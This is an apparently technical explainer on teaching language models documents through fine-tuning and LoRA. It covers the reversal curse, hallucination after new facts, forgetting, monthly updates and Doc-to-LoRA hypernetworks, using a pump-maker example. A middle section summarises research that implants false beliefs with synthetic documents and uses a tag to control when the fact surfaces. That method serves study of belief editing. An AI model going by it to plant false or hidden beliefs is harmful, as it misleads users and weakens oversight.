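$$\log p(x_1,\ldots,x_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}).$$

The model is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it. In "The KP-40 takes seal 7731-C", it predicts the part number from text that includes "KP-40", but it predicts "KP-40" from only the word "The". It is never trained to predict "KP-40" from "7731-C", so nothing in the training raises the probability of "KP-40" given "7731-C".

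Results from models with a different training objective support this explanation. GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in a text, got about 80% on a reversed task where Llama got 0%, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023). In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that a model answers reversed questions only if its training required it to predict the missing name. Even then, its internal states suggested that it had stored the two directions as separate entries. For the pump company, "the KP-40 takes 7731-C" and "7731-C fits the KP-40" are therefore best treated as two facts to teach.

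One way to teach a fact in both directions is to train on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names left intact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that this greatly improved answers to reversed questions. A simpler option for a company that already generates questions is to generate them in both directions.

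*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, however, that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always give a valid inverse. If the KP-40 and KP-50 both take seal 7731-C, "Which pump takes 7731-C?" has two correct answers. A generator given only the KP-40 manual will write a training answer that omits the KP-50.

### Fine-tuning compared with context

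Reversal is one case of a more general difference between fine-tuning and prompting. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either through fine-tuning or in its prompt, and compared how far it could generalize beyond the exact statements.

The model answered reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities almost perfectly when its prompt contained the whole dataset. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, although guessing among the four names would have given 25%. It tended to choose names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description.

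Another test used 69 short arguments of the form "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because some of the conclusions resemble ordinary word associations, but putting the same material in the prompt worked much better.

The difference was smaller on a richer dataset. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. "Dogs" became "gruds" and "mammals" became "abmes". The fine-tuned model now got some reversals right, probably because it could also infer the answer from related statements. For example, the statement that eagles have wings suggests that they are birds. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked moderately better overall. When the articles gave only a category's parent category,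 the model had trouble inferring the rest with either method.

Because models did better with information in the prompt than after fine-tuning on it, Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve the training data. They had a model rephrase and reverse single sentences. They also put the whole collection in its prompt, picked one document, and asked for everything that followed from combining that document with the others. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did nearly as well as prompting on the celebrity test and often better on the other tests, but the held-out categories remained difficult.

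This affects how the pump company should generate its questions. A generator that reads one piece of a manual at a time can't write the question about pumping oil, because the seal's number is in the manual and its weakness is in the parts list. The generator needs both documents in its prompt. For a large collection, the company would have to choose which documents to pair, perhaps by searching for shared part numbers.

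The study used one model, multiple-choice scoring and mostly nonsense words, so the gap may be larger or smaller for real manuals. Even its longest test prompts included only an eighth of the documents, because the model handled longer ones poorly.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) ran a similar comparison in *New News*, using rank-16 LoRA on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 75 plausible news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$. A model asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4 has to apply this definition, as well as remember it, to get 28.

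Models with at least three billion parameters did well with the news in the prompt and poorly after training on the news text. Park and colleagues then had each model write 1,024 training conversations per news item. Paraphrases helped little, written-out consequences helped more, and questions with answers helped most. After training on these, the larger models did almost as well in mathematics and coding as they did with the news in the prompt, but a gap remained for discoveries, sporting records and world events. Back and colleagues also found that questions with answers were the best format for recall.

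They also found that the model learned almost nothing when each training conversation began with the news item and continued with a question about it. Their explanation is that the model could already predict the answer from the news item in the conversation, so the loss was low and training barely changed the weights. They call this contextual shadowing. The pump company should therefore leave the KP-40 paragraph out of its question-and-answer examples. Training on whole manuals has the same problem, since manuals define a term early and use it later.

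### New facts and wrong answers elsewhere

The model should say that it doesn't know when asked about the KP-45. Fine-tuning on new facts may make this less likely, and it can also damage answers about other subjects. The best-known evidence is in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). A hallucination here is a wrong answer to a question the model should be able to answer from its earlier training.

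Researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times with different example prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest.

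A simple linear formula described the test accuracy, in per cent:

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,K-8.3\,U$$

- $K$ is the number of known facts that the model has learned to answer, as a fraction of all training examples.
- $U$ is the same fraction for unknown facts.

If half the training examples are unknown, learning all of them raises $U$ from 0 to 0.5 and should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured fall, from 43.0% to 38.8%, was about the same. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on questions that the model had originally answered correctly every time fell much further, from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

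Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training data. These remedies make sense for a company that wants to teach a style of answering, but they don't help one that wants to teach new part numbers, because training would either end before the model learned them or leave them out.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and tested whether LoRA prevents it. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. With ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% and then fell to 78%. With LoRA at various ranks, or several other ways of limiting changes to the weights, accuracy ended between 78% and 84%. A small adapter therefore does little to prevent the drop in accuracy if it has learned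 the new facts.

Choosing which layers to train doesn't solve the problem either. When only the attention layers were trained, accuracy on the old facts stayed at 93%, but the model learned 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers taught it 94% of the new facts but lowered accuracy on the old ones to 78%. The feed-forward layers also work best for storing documents in an adapter.

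The remedy that worked was self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained on everything with an extra penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual next-token loss, and $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of the frozen copy. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. Accuracy on old facts ended at 91%, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Unlike the teacher in context distillation, the frozen copy is not given the new material. It is used only to keep the model's other answers from changing. This result is for fine-tuning without LoRA, so the pump company would need to check that the method also works with an adapter.

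The two papers disagree about why the damage happens. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model learns a habit of giving answers that aren't based on what it knows, since training on questions about where places are also worsened its answers about who founded companies. Kaplan and colleagues found that the names in the new facts matter most. When they taught a model facts about invented but realistic names, it made mistakes about similar real ones. For instance, after learning that a made-up town was in Greece, it gave wrong answers about Milan. When the names were random strings of characters, even a million new facts did almost no damage. If the model were only learning a bad habit or running out of capacity, the random strings should have done just as much harm.

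Interference between similar names is therefore the better explanation for most of the damage. For the pump company, this suggests that errors are more likely on questions about an older KP-30, which the base model may know from public manuals, than on questions about geography.

A habit of answering may still explain what happens with the KP-45. Gekhman and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to respond to unfamiliar examples. If so, a model trained only to reply with part numbers will probably answer an unfamiliar question with a part number. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related result, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

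The same tendency can be useful. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", the model declined to answer about two fifths of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Accuracy no longer fell with longer training. The company can't use "I don't know" as the answer for facts it wants to teach, but it can add questions about pumps and details outside the collection, with the answer that the manuals don't cover them. It would need to test whether the model then distinguishes correctly between the KP-40 and the KP-45 when deciding whether to answer.

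### How firmly trained facts hold

A model can repeat a fact without using it anywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with false facts, which show clearly whether an answer comes from the new training or the old. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with rank-64 LoRA. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that assumed the fact was true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.

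The researchers define the depth of a model's "belief" by three measurable things. The first is whether the model uses a fact it was taught in indirect tasks. For example, if it has learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they ask it to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is whether the model keeps to the fact when challenged. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The third is whether the model's internal state represents the fact as true, which they tested with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones based on that state.

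| Kind of false fact | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held under challenge; even the strictest probes took it for true |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held under challenge; three of five passed the strictest probes |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held; the strictest probes detected it |
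| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way |

Training on blatantly false facts gave inconsistent results. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When trained in the same way on more plausible facts, Qwen3-32B rarely changed its answer, however long it reasoned.

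Facts given in the prompt held up much less well than facts trained into the weights. A well-written prompt got the model to use the false fact in its work, but the model usually dropped it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training the model to accept facts from the prompt helps, but the model still abandons them more easily under repeated argument than facts trained into the weights.

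Training on an ordinary manual won't teach facts this firmly. Each false fact took 20 million tokens, or about 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, while the pump company might have a few dozen examples for each service interval. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents before a model began to prefer the false fact. Facts about a new pump should take fewer because they don't have to replace an old fact, but training on a few questions may teach the model the answer without teaching it what follows from that answer. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents, the model did just as well on direct questions but clearly worse on indirect ones.

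Back and colleagues' CounterFact scores don't show whether a model would use a new fact indirectly or keep to it under challenge.

### Errors, contradictions and old versions

Plausible errors are the most likely to remain in a real collection, and they are also the ones the model is most likely to learn. For example, a manual for a new pump might give a service interval of 8,000 hours when the correct figure is 6,000. The wrong figure looks reasonable, and nothing in the base model's training would contradict it. Asking the adapted model to check its answer probably won't expose the mistake.

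Suppose the company then publishes a correction. The manual, a brochure and three service bulletins still list 8,000 hours, and one notice lists the correct figure of 6,000. If each document yields one training example for the same question, the next-token training loss is lowest when the model gives 8,000 a probability of five sixths. A model that always picks its most probable answer would then give the old figure every time.

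Labelling the notice as official may not change this much. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and this didn't affect how well the fact took hold. The fact took hold better when the documents agreed with one another and stated it directly. They mention earlier work in which models favoured sources that looked trustworthy, so the question isn't settled. They also varied credibility among documents that all supported the same claim, which is an easier case than two conflicting versions.

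The company should therefore resolve contradictions in its documents before it generates training data. It can delete the old figure, or keep it and say in the question when it applied, as in "What was the KP-40's seal interval before the September correction?" If old pumps still follow an old manual, each question needs to include the model year or serial number.

Retrieving the corrected page is not a safe substitute for retraining an outdated adapter. In most of Park and colleagues' runs, models at some point became worse at using a news item in the prompt while being trained on that item, though longer training often restored the ability. A company that relies on the prompt to override its adapter should test whether the model follows the prompt when the two conflict.

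### Naming the source

A model can learn a fact from a document without learning which document it came from. Slocum and colleagues asked their models which false claim they had recently been trained on. Some could name it, but they named it about as often when asked for a true claim. The models seem to have mentioned the subject because training had made it prominent, so their answers aren't evidence that they had learned where it came from.

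Two changes to the training made such answers rare without removing the fact from the model. One was the added web pages, and the other was a short tag at the start of each document. The tag was excluded from the training loss, so the model learned to bring up the fact unprompted mainly after that tag. The pump company might well want this, since customers asking about garden hoses don't need to hear about the KP-40, but it leaves the model even less able to describe what it was trained on.

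The company can teach the model which document each fact comes from as an additional fact, but the order of the wording matters here as well. "According to the KP-40 manual, the seal is 7731-C" trains the model to produce the part number after the title. To answer "Which document gives the KP-40's seal number?", the model also needs examples in which the title comes last. The title it gives could still be wrong, as could a page number that an adapter supplies.

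Using one adapter per document gives better evidence of an answer's source, because the software can track which adapter is attached. An engineer can detach the adapter and ask the same question again. If the base model can't produce 7731-C, the number very likely came from the KP-40 adapter, and so from that manual. This test identifies the document but not the page, and it doesn't show that the model reproduced the page correctly.

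## What does the model forget?

A model that learns documents through a LoRA adapter can lose skills that the base model had and forget documents that the adapter learned earlier. One round of training on a single document seems to do little harm to general skills. Repeated rounds do more harm, because each one changes the weights that store the earlier documents. For a small collection, the safest remedy is to keep all the training data and train a new adapter from the base model whenever the documents change.

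### Why learning one thing damages another

Each weight in a network helps to process many kinds of text. A weight that affects how the model completes a sentence about the KP-40 may also affect how it completes a line of computer code or a sentence about the older KP-30. Training on the KP-40 manual moves that weight in whatever direction lowers the loss on the manual, whether or not this suits the other text. For one small training step, the effect on the other text is approximately

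$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{new}})\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta)-\eta\;g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights in training, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.
- $L_{\text{old}}$ is the loss on text that the model already handles well.
- $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ are gradients. They list how fast the loss on the new and the old text rises as each weight increases.

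If the gradients mostly agree, their dot product is positive and the step lowers the loss on both texts. If they conflict, the dot product is negative and the loss on the old text rises. For example, in a model with two weights, where $g_{\text{new}}=(3,1)$ and $g_{\text{old}}=(-1,2)$, the dot product is −3 + 2 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers the loss on the new text by about 0.1 and raises the loss on the old text by about 0.01.

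One such step does hardly any harm, but a training run takes hundreds or thousands of them. In pre-training, the old text would soon come up again and move the weights back, but a set of pump manuals contains nothing that would do this. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic problem this way. Because a model always uses the same parameters, new training interferes with old unless the model trains on everything at once.

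LoRA limits what the model forgets. The adapter changes a layer's output by $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$, which is zero for any input $x$ that has no component along the rows of $A$. At rank 16, the adapter responds to only 16 directions out of 4,096, and a random input would have on average 0.4% of its squared length in them. But inputs from real text aren't random, and training turns the rows of $A$ towards features that are common in the training examples. Some of these features, such as the signs that a question has just ended, also occur in text unrelated to pumps.

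The rank also doesn't limit the size of the change along those 16 directions. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention. Its results suggest a fairly sharp transition from not forgetting to forgetting, which depends on the size of the low-rank change and the depth of the network.

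Detaching the adapter restores the frozen base model exactly, so forgetting only affects requests that use the adapter. The pump company could attach it for support questions and leave it off when its staff use the same model to write code. But detaching doesn't bring back an earlier version of the adapter. If July's training overwrote facts from June, the company needs a saved copy of the June adapter to recover them.

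### LoRA and full fine-tuning in 2024

The best-known measurements come from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B to write code or do mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of plain text or a smaller set of questions with answers. They measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The scores below are percentages, with LoRA at rank 256 except where the table gives another rank:

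| Training data | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA | Old skills, full fine-tuning | Old skills, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, plain text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, plain text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The new-skill scores are the best each method reached, and the old-skill scores don't always come from the same point in training. LoRA preserved old skills much better after training on code, but only slightly better after training on mathematics. Models generally learned less and forgot less at lower ranks, and they forgot more with longer training.

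Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that a model that changes less will forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned equally well. For code questions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the new skill and forgot less, but for mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slight advantage. LoRA also forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of restraining training.

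Training on questions with answers caused more forgetting than training on plain text, which matters because most document adapters are trained on questions. But the question runs made up to 16 passes over their data, totaling more than a billion tokens, and a few manuals would need far less training. The mathematics text caused the least forgetting because it is largely ordinary English sentences, similar to the model's earlier training data. Manuals are also mostly ordinary prose, apart from part numbers and tables.

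### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause of forgetting inside the weight matrices. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term reacts to one input direction $v_i$ and produces output in one direction $u_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets its strength. They compared the strongest directions in each fine-tuned matrix with all the directions in the original matrix. An intruder dimension is a direction $y_j$ in the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the original directions $x_i$:

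$$\max_i \cos(y_j,x_i)<\varepsilon$$

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers tried many values of the threshold $\varepsilon$. Among the ten strongest directions in each matrix, full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder, while LoRA produced many. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA still produced intruders at rank 256, but an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none.

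Models with more intruders tended to forget more. For RoBERTa, a small language model, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on text like its original training data was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match in order. For Llama-2-7B it was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task. High learning rates produced more intruders, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

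To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 256, they cut its strength to 30%. Forgetting fell by 33.3%, and accuracy on the new task fell by 0.1%. In one of the RoBERTa models, cutting it to 70% reduced forgetting by 33.2% and left accuracy unchanged. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting. So did weakening an original direction of similar strength, which shows that the benefit didn't come from shrinking the weights in general.

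This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting, but it doesn't show that they cause all of it, because about two thirds of the forgetting remained in both examples. The evidence also comes from tasks such as mathematics, code and sentence classification, not documents.

Their results suggest an easy precaution, which is to set $\alpha$ to twice the rank. Adapters trained this way had fewer intruders and caused less forgetting than adapters with $\alpha$ fixed at 8, with the same accuracy on the new task. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues followed this rule in their document tests, but Figuerola Hurtado set $\alpha$ much lower.

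### General skills after learning a document

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tested forgetting with adapters that hold documents. They took three adapters from each of their five collections and ran the adapted models on four benchmarks: GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval for coding, IFEval for following instructions and MMLU for general knowledge. They compared LoRA with several other methods, including MLP adapters, which are small extra networks inserted into each layer. These were the results on Qwen3-8B:

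| Method | Scores compared with the base model |
|---|---|
| LoRA | Unchanged at every rank |
| MLP adapters with an inner width up to 384 | Stable |
| Wider MLP adapters | Lower on all four; mathematics fell from about 92 to about 60 |
| Full fine-tuning | Severe losses, larger than for any low-rank adapter |
| Cartridges | 6% lower on average; coding fell 16 points at high compression |
| Compaction | Unchanged at every compression rate |

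Cartridges, the small trained KV caches, did much more damage to Gemma-3-12B. Its score fell from 88.7 to 36.1 in mathematics, from 83.5 to 54.4 in coding, from 78.4 to 39.2 in instruction following and from 72.6 to 56.9 in general knowledge. The researchers think this is why the model answered questions about the documents so badly with Cartridges. A trained cache can therefore impair a model's existing abilities even when its weights are frozen.

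The researchers credit LoRA's good result to its low rank, because MLP adapters with as many parameters lowered the model's scores and LoRA did not. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from where the two methods act and how they transform their input. The learning rate also mattered a great deal. One of the widest MLP adapters scored only 24 on mathematics at the higher of two learning rates, so the researchers used the lower rate.

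LoRA's result is encouraging for the pump company, but it comes from a mild case, since each adapter held only one document. An adapter for a hundred manuals would need much more training. The benchmarks also don't measure damage to facts close to the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA did little to protect other well-known facts when a model learned new ones. That finding is compatible with the benchmark results, because a model may still solve equations while giving the wrong seal for an older pump. None of the four benchmarks tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

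### A new batch every month

The pump company will keep publishing manuals. Each month, it could continue training the same adapter on the new manuals, or merge the adapter into the model and train a new adapter for the merged model.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the model after each task and starting the next with a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. After that, performance on earlier tasks fell much faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. LoRA's advantage in a single round of training may therefore disappear over many rounds, although RoBERTa is far smaller than the models companies now use.

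In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model forgets earlier facts when updated with SEAL, a method in which the model learns to write its own training data. They updated Qwen2.5-7B on eight encyclopedia passages, one at a time, and after each update asked questions about all the passages so far. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. They had rewarded SEAL only for learning each passage in isolation, so its training didn't encourage it to preserve the others. *STABLE* (2025) proposes testing every update for forgetting, then accepting it, scaling it down or rejecting it.

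Revisions may cause more forgetting than additions. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports tests on an adapter that already held a set of facts. With ordinary LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, the forgetting rate was 12.19% after the adapter learned a different dataset and 55.28% after it learned a stream of changes to facts over time. The second rate was measured on stored facts that were not supposed to change. In the pump example, correcting the KP-40's service interval could damage the model's recall of its part number. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that similar names interfere also suggests this, since a revision concerns the same products as the facts around it.

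The company can measure forgetting with the method in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), which uses a stream of 100 passages. After each update $i$, the tester asks the model the questions for every passage $j$ up to that point and records the accuracy as $M_{i,j}$. For example, $M_{3,3}$ shows how well the model learned the third passage, and $M_{100,3}$ shows how much of it remains after the last update. The model forgot the passage if the first score is high and the second is low, but never learned it if both are low.

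### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tested LoRA on a harder stream of data, teaching a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Each training step used only paraphrases of a single fact, up to 64 of them. They then tested the model on Natural Questions, a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA, and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, the alternative they proposed.

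The method needs a model with a memory layer. In this model, the layer replaced one feed-forward block with a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, and for every token the layer uses only the few slots whose keys match best. Different subjects can therefore use mostly different parameters. Some slots still serve general purposes such as grammar, so training every slot that a new fact uses would still damage other abilities. The method gives each slot a score and updates only the highest-scoring ones, 500 per step for the trivia facts:

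$$s_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

- $c_i$ is the number of times the new batch uses slot $i$.
- $|B|$ is the number of comparison batches of ordinary web text, here 1,000.
- $n_i$ is the number of comparison batches that use slot $i$.

A slot that all 1,000 batches use has a score of zero, because the logarithm of 1,001/1,001 is zero. For a slot that only nine batches use, the logarithm is about 4.6. If the KP-40 text used both slots equally often, only the second could change.

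LoRA's 71% fall on Natural Questions was small in points, because the small model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 to begin with. The training algorithm also affected the results. The main comparison used the best algorithm for each method, AdamW for LoRA and plain gradient descent for sparse memory. With plain gradient descent, LoRA at its best setting scored 0.58 on the trivia facts and 0.09 on Natural Questions, so it forgot less than with AdamW but also learned less. Sparse memory still did better, with over 0.7 on the trivia facts.

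In a test closer to the pump company's situation, the researchers split Wikipedia articles into 1,824 pieces and trained a model on varied rewrites of one piece at a time. With LoRA or full fine-tuning, the model learned the material as well as it did with sparse memory, but forgot more of everything else. Training on one piece at a time probably caused part of this forgetting, and a company could avoid that order by shuffling its manuals together before training.

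Most available models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pre-trained models and reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting. In the same tests, full fine-tuning taught the model little and badly damaged its mathematical ability. Because the comparison was with full fine-tuning, it doesn't show how the method compares with LoRA on such models.

### What the remedies cost

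Suppose the pump company adds an equal batch of manuals every month for a year, and count the training on one batch as one unit of work. The approaches then compare as follows:

| Approach | Units of training in a year | Effect on earlier manuals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue one adapter | 12 | They fade | Losses build up |
| Continue it and replay an equal amount of old data | 23 | They fade more slowly | Each old fact gets less practice every month |
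| Continue it with a penalty on drift | About 12 | Depends on the starting point of the penalty | Less or slower learning |
| Update sparse memory slots | 12 | They should fade less | Needs a model with memory layers |
| Train a separate adapter each month | 12 | No change | Software has to pick the right adapter |
| Retrain from the base model on everything | 78 | The adapter learns them again each time | Work grows with the collection |

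Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. The old examples have to include questions from earlier manuals to preserve their facts, and general text to preserve the base model's skills, depending on what the company wants to keep. If December's training data is half old and half new, the eleven earlier batches share the old half, so each old example gets about an eleventh as much practice as a new one. Lin and colleagues object that the more a model has learned, the more it has to rehearse, though they argue this without measuring it. The objection has little force for a dozen manuals. The base model's original training data may not be available, but Biderman and colleagues note that replay data can also be generated during training.

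A penalty on drift adds a charge for moving the weights. In a simple version, the loss becomes

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\sum_i h_i\,\delta_i^2$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ from the base model, $h_i$ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) estimates this dependence from sample data and reports about four percentage points less forgetting than with ordinary LoRA. A stronger penalty saved more of the old skills but made the model learn less, or more slowly. Sample data that covered more of the old skills gave better protection.

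This penalty protects the base model's skills, but it would tend to erase last month's manuals, because learning them moved the model away from the base model. To protect the manuals, the company would have to measure drift from last month's adapter. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation penalises changes in the model's answers instead of its weights, but the choice of starting point matters in the same way.

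Using separate adapters keeps the model from forgetting earlier manuals, because training a new adapter does not change the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate for this reason. However, the system must then choose which adapter to use, and search errors at this step lowered scores in tests by Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues.

Retraining from the base model avoids the effects of training in sequence, because the adapter learns old and new manuals together. The SEAL experiments suggest that learning many passages together reduces accuracy fairly little. Accuracy was 47.0% when Zweiger and colleagues trained on one passage at a time, starting afresh for each, and 43.8% when they trained on 200 passages together, compared with 32.7% without training. The company can also leave out manuals it has replaced, and it has to generate questions only for the new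 ones. As the collection grows, however, the adapter may need a higher rank to store it.

The extra training is manageable on a small scale. Figuerola Hurtado's adapter for 15 documents took about an hour and a quarter to train. If each monthly batch is that size and training time grows in proportion, retraining on the full collection every month takes about 98 hours of computing a year, compared with 15 hours for updating a single adapter with only the new batch. With the heavier distillation that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, at four GPU-hours per manual, adding one manual a month would take 312 GPU-hours a year instead of 48. If that is too much computing, a company could retrain every third month and use separate adapters for the manuals published in between, which would reduce the number of times a manual is trained on from 78 a year to 38.

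## Can an adapter be generated without training?

A hypernetwork can generate an adapter for a short document without further training. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. After one long training run on many documents, it can produce a LoRA adapter for a new document in under a second. With such an adapter, a model answers questions about a single short passage fairly well. Accuracy falls when the document is long, when several adapters are attached at once, or when the document contradicts what the base model learned in pre-training. For manuals that customers will ask about for months, a trained adapter is still the better choice.

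### From task descriptions to documents

A hypernetwork moves most of the computation from each document to a single training run in advance. Once the hypernetwork has trained on millions of other texts, the pump company can use it to produce an adapter for a new manual without generating questions or running any training steps.

Two systems from 2025 came first. Text-to-LoRA, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, generates an adapter from a description of a task. According to Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA*, a plain-language description is enough to adapt a model to a task the hypernetwork wasn't trained on. Generative Adapter, by Chen and colleagues, generates an adapter from a document instead. They trained its hypernetwork by next-token prediction, first on general text and then on existing question-and-answer sets.

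*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) compares Text-to-LoRA and Generative Adapter with Sakana AI's successor to them, also called Doc-to-LoRA. Text-to-LoRA was fast but stored little of a document's content. On questions about short passages with Mistral-7B, Generative Adapter's answers contained 64% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 84% for Doc-to-LoRA and 92% with the passage in the prompt. Generative Adapter scored higher on a measure that also penalises extra words, but only because its answers were shorter.

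### How Doc-to-LoRA works

The base model first processes the document with its weights frozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. The hypernetwork takes these activations as input, so it can use the base model's existing ability to process language.

A paragraph produces far fewer activations than a chapter, but the adapter must have a fixed shape. Doc-to-LoRA solves this with a Perceiver, a network that uses attention to reduce an input of any length to a fixed number of vectors. At each layer of the base model, the Perceiver's eight learned queries attend to the activations of all the tokens. After eight rounds of attention, the Perceiver has eight vectors. An output stage turns each vector into one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, which gives an adapter of rank 8.

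Doc-to-LoRA adapts only the last matrix in each feed-forward block. For Gemma-2-2B, the main test model, the hypernetwork's output stage expands each vector from 512 numbers to 11,520. The adapter has 2.4 million parameters across 26 layers, and the hypernetwork has 309 million.

In the main experiments, the software cuts longer documents into chunks of about 8,000 tokens, generates a rank-8 adapter for each chunk and concatenates the adapters, which sums their corrections. A 60,000-token manual would produce eight chunks and a rank-64 adapter.

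The hypernetwork learns by context distillation. Ordinary distillation adjusts one adapter for one document. Here, training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$ so that the adapters it generates work for many documents:

$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{d,q,y}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_0(\cdot\mid d,q,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;p_{H_\phi(d)}(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

- $H_\phi(d)$ is the adapter that the hypernetwork generates for document $d$.
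- $p_{H_\phi(d)}$ gives the model's probabilities with that adapter attached and no document in the prompt.
- $p_0$ gives the base model's probabilities with the document in the prompt.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the documents, questions $q$ and answers $y$ in the training set.

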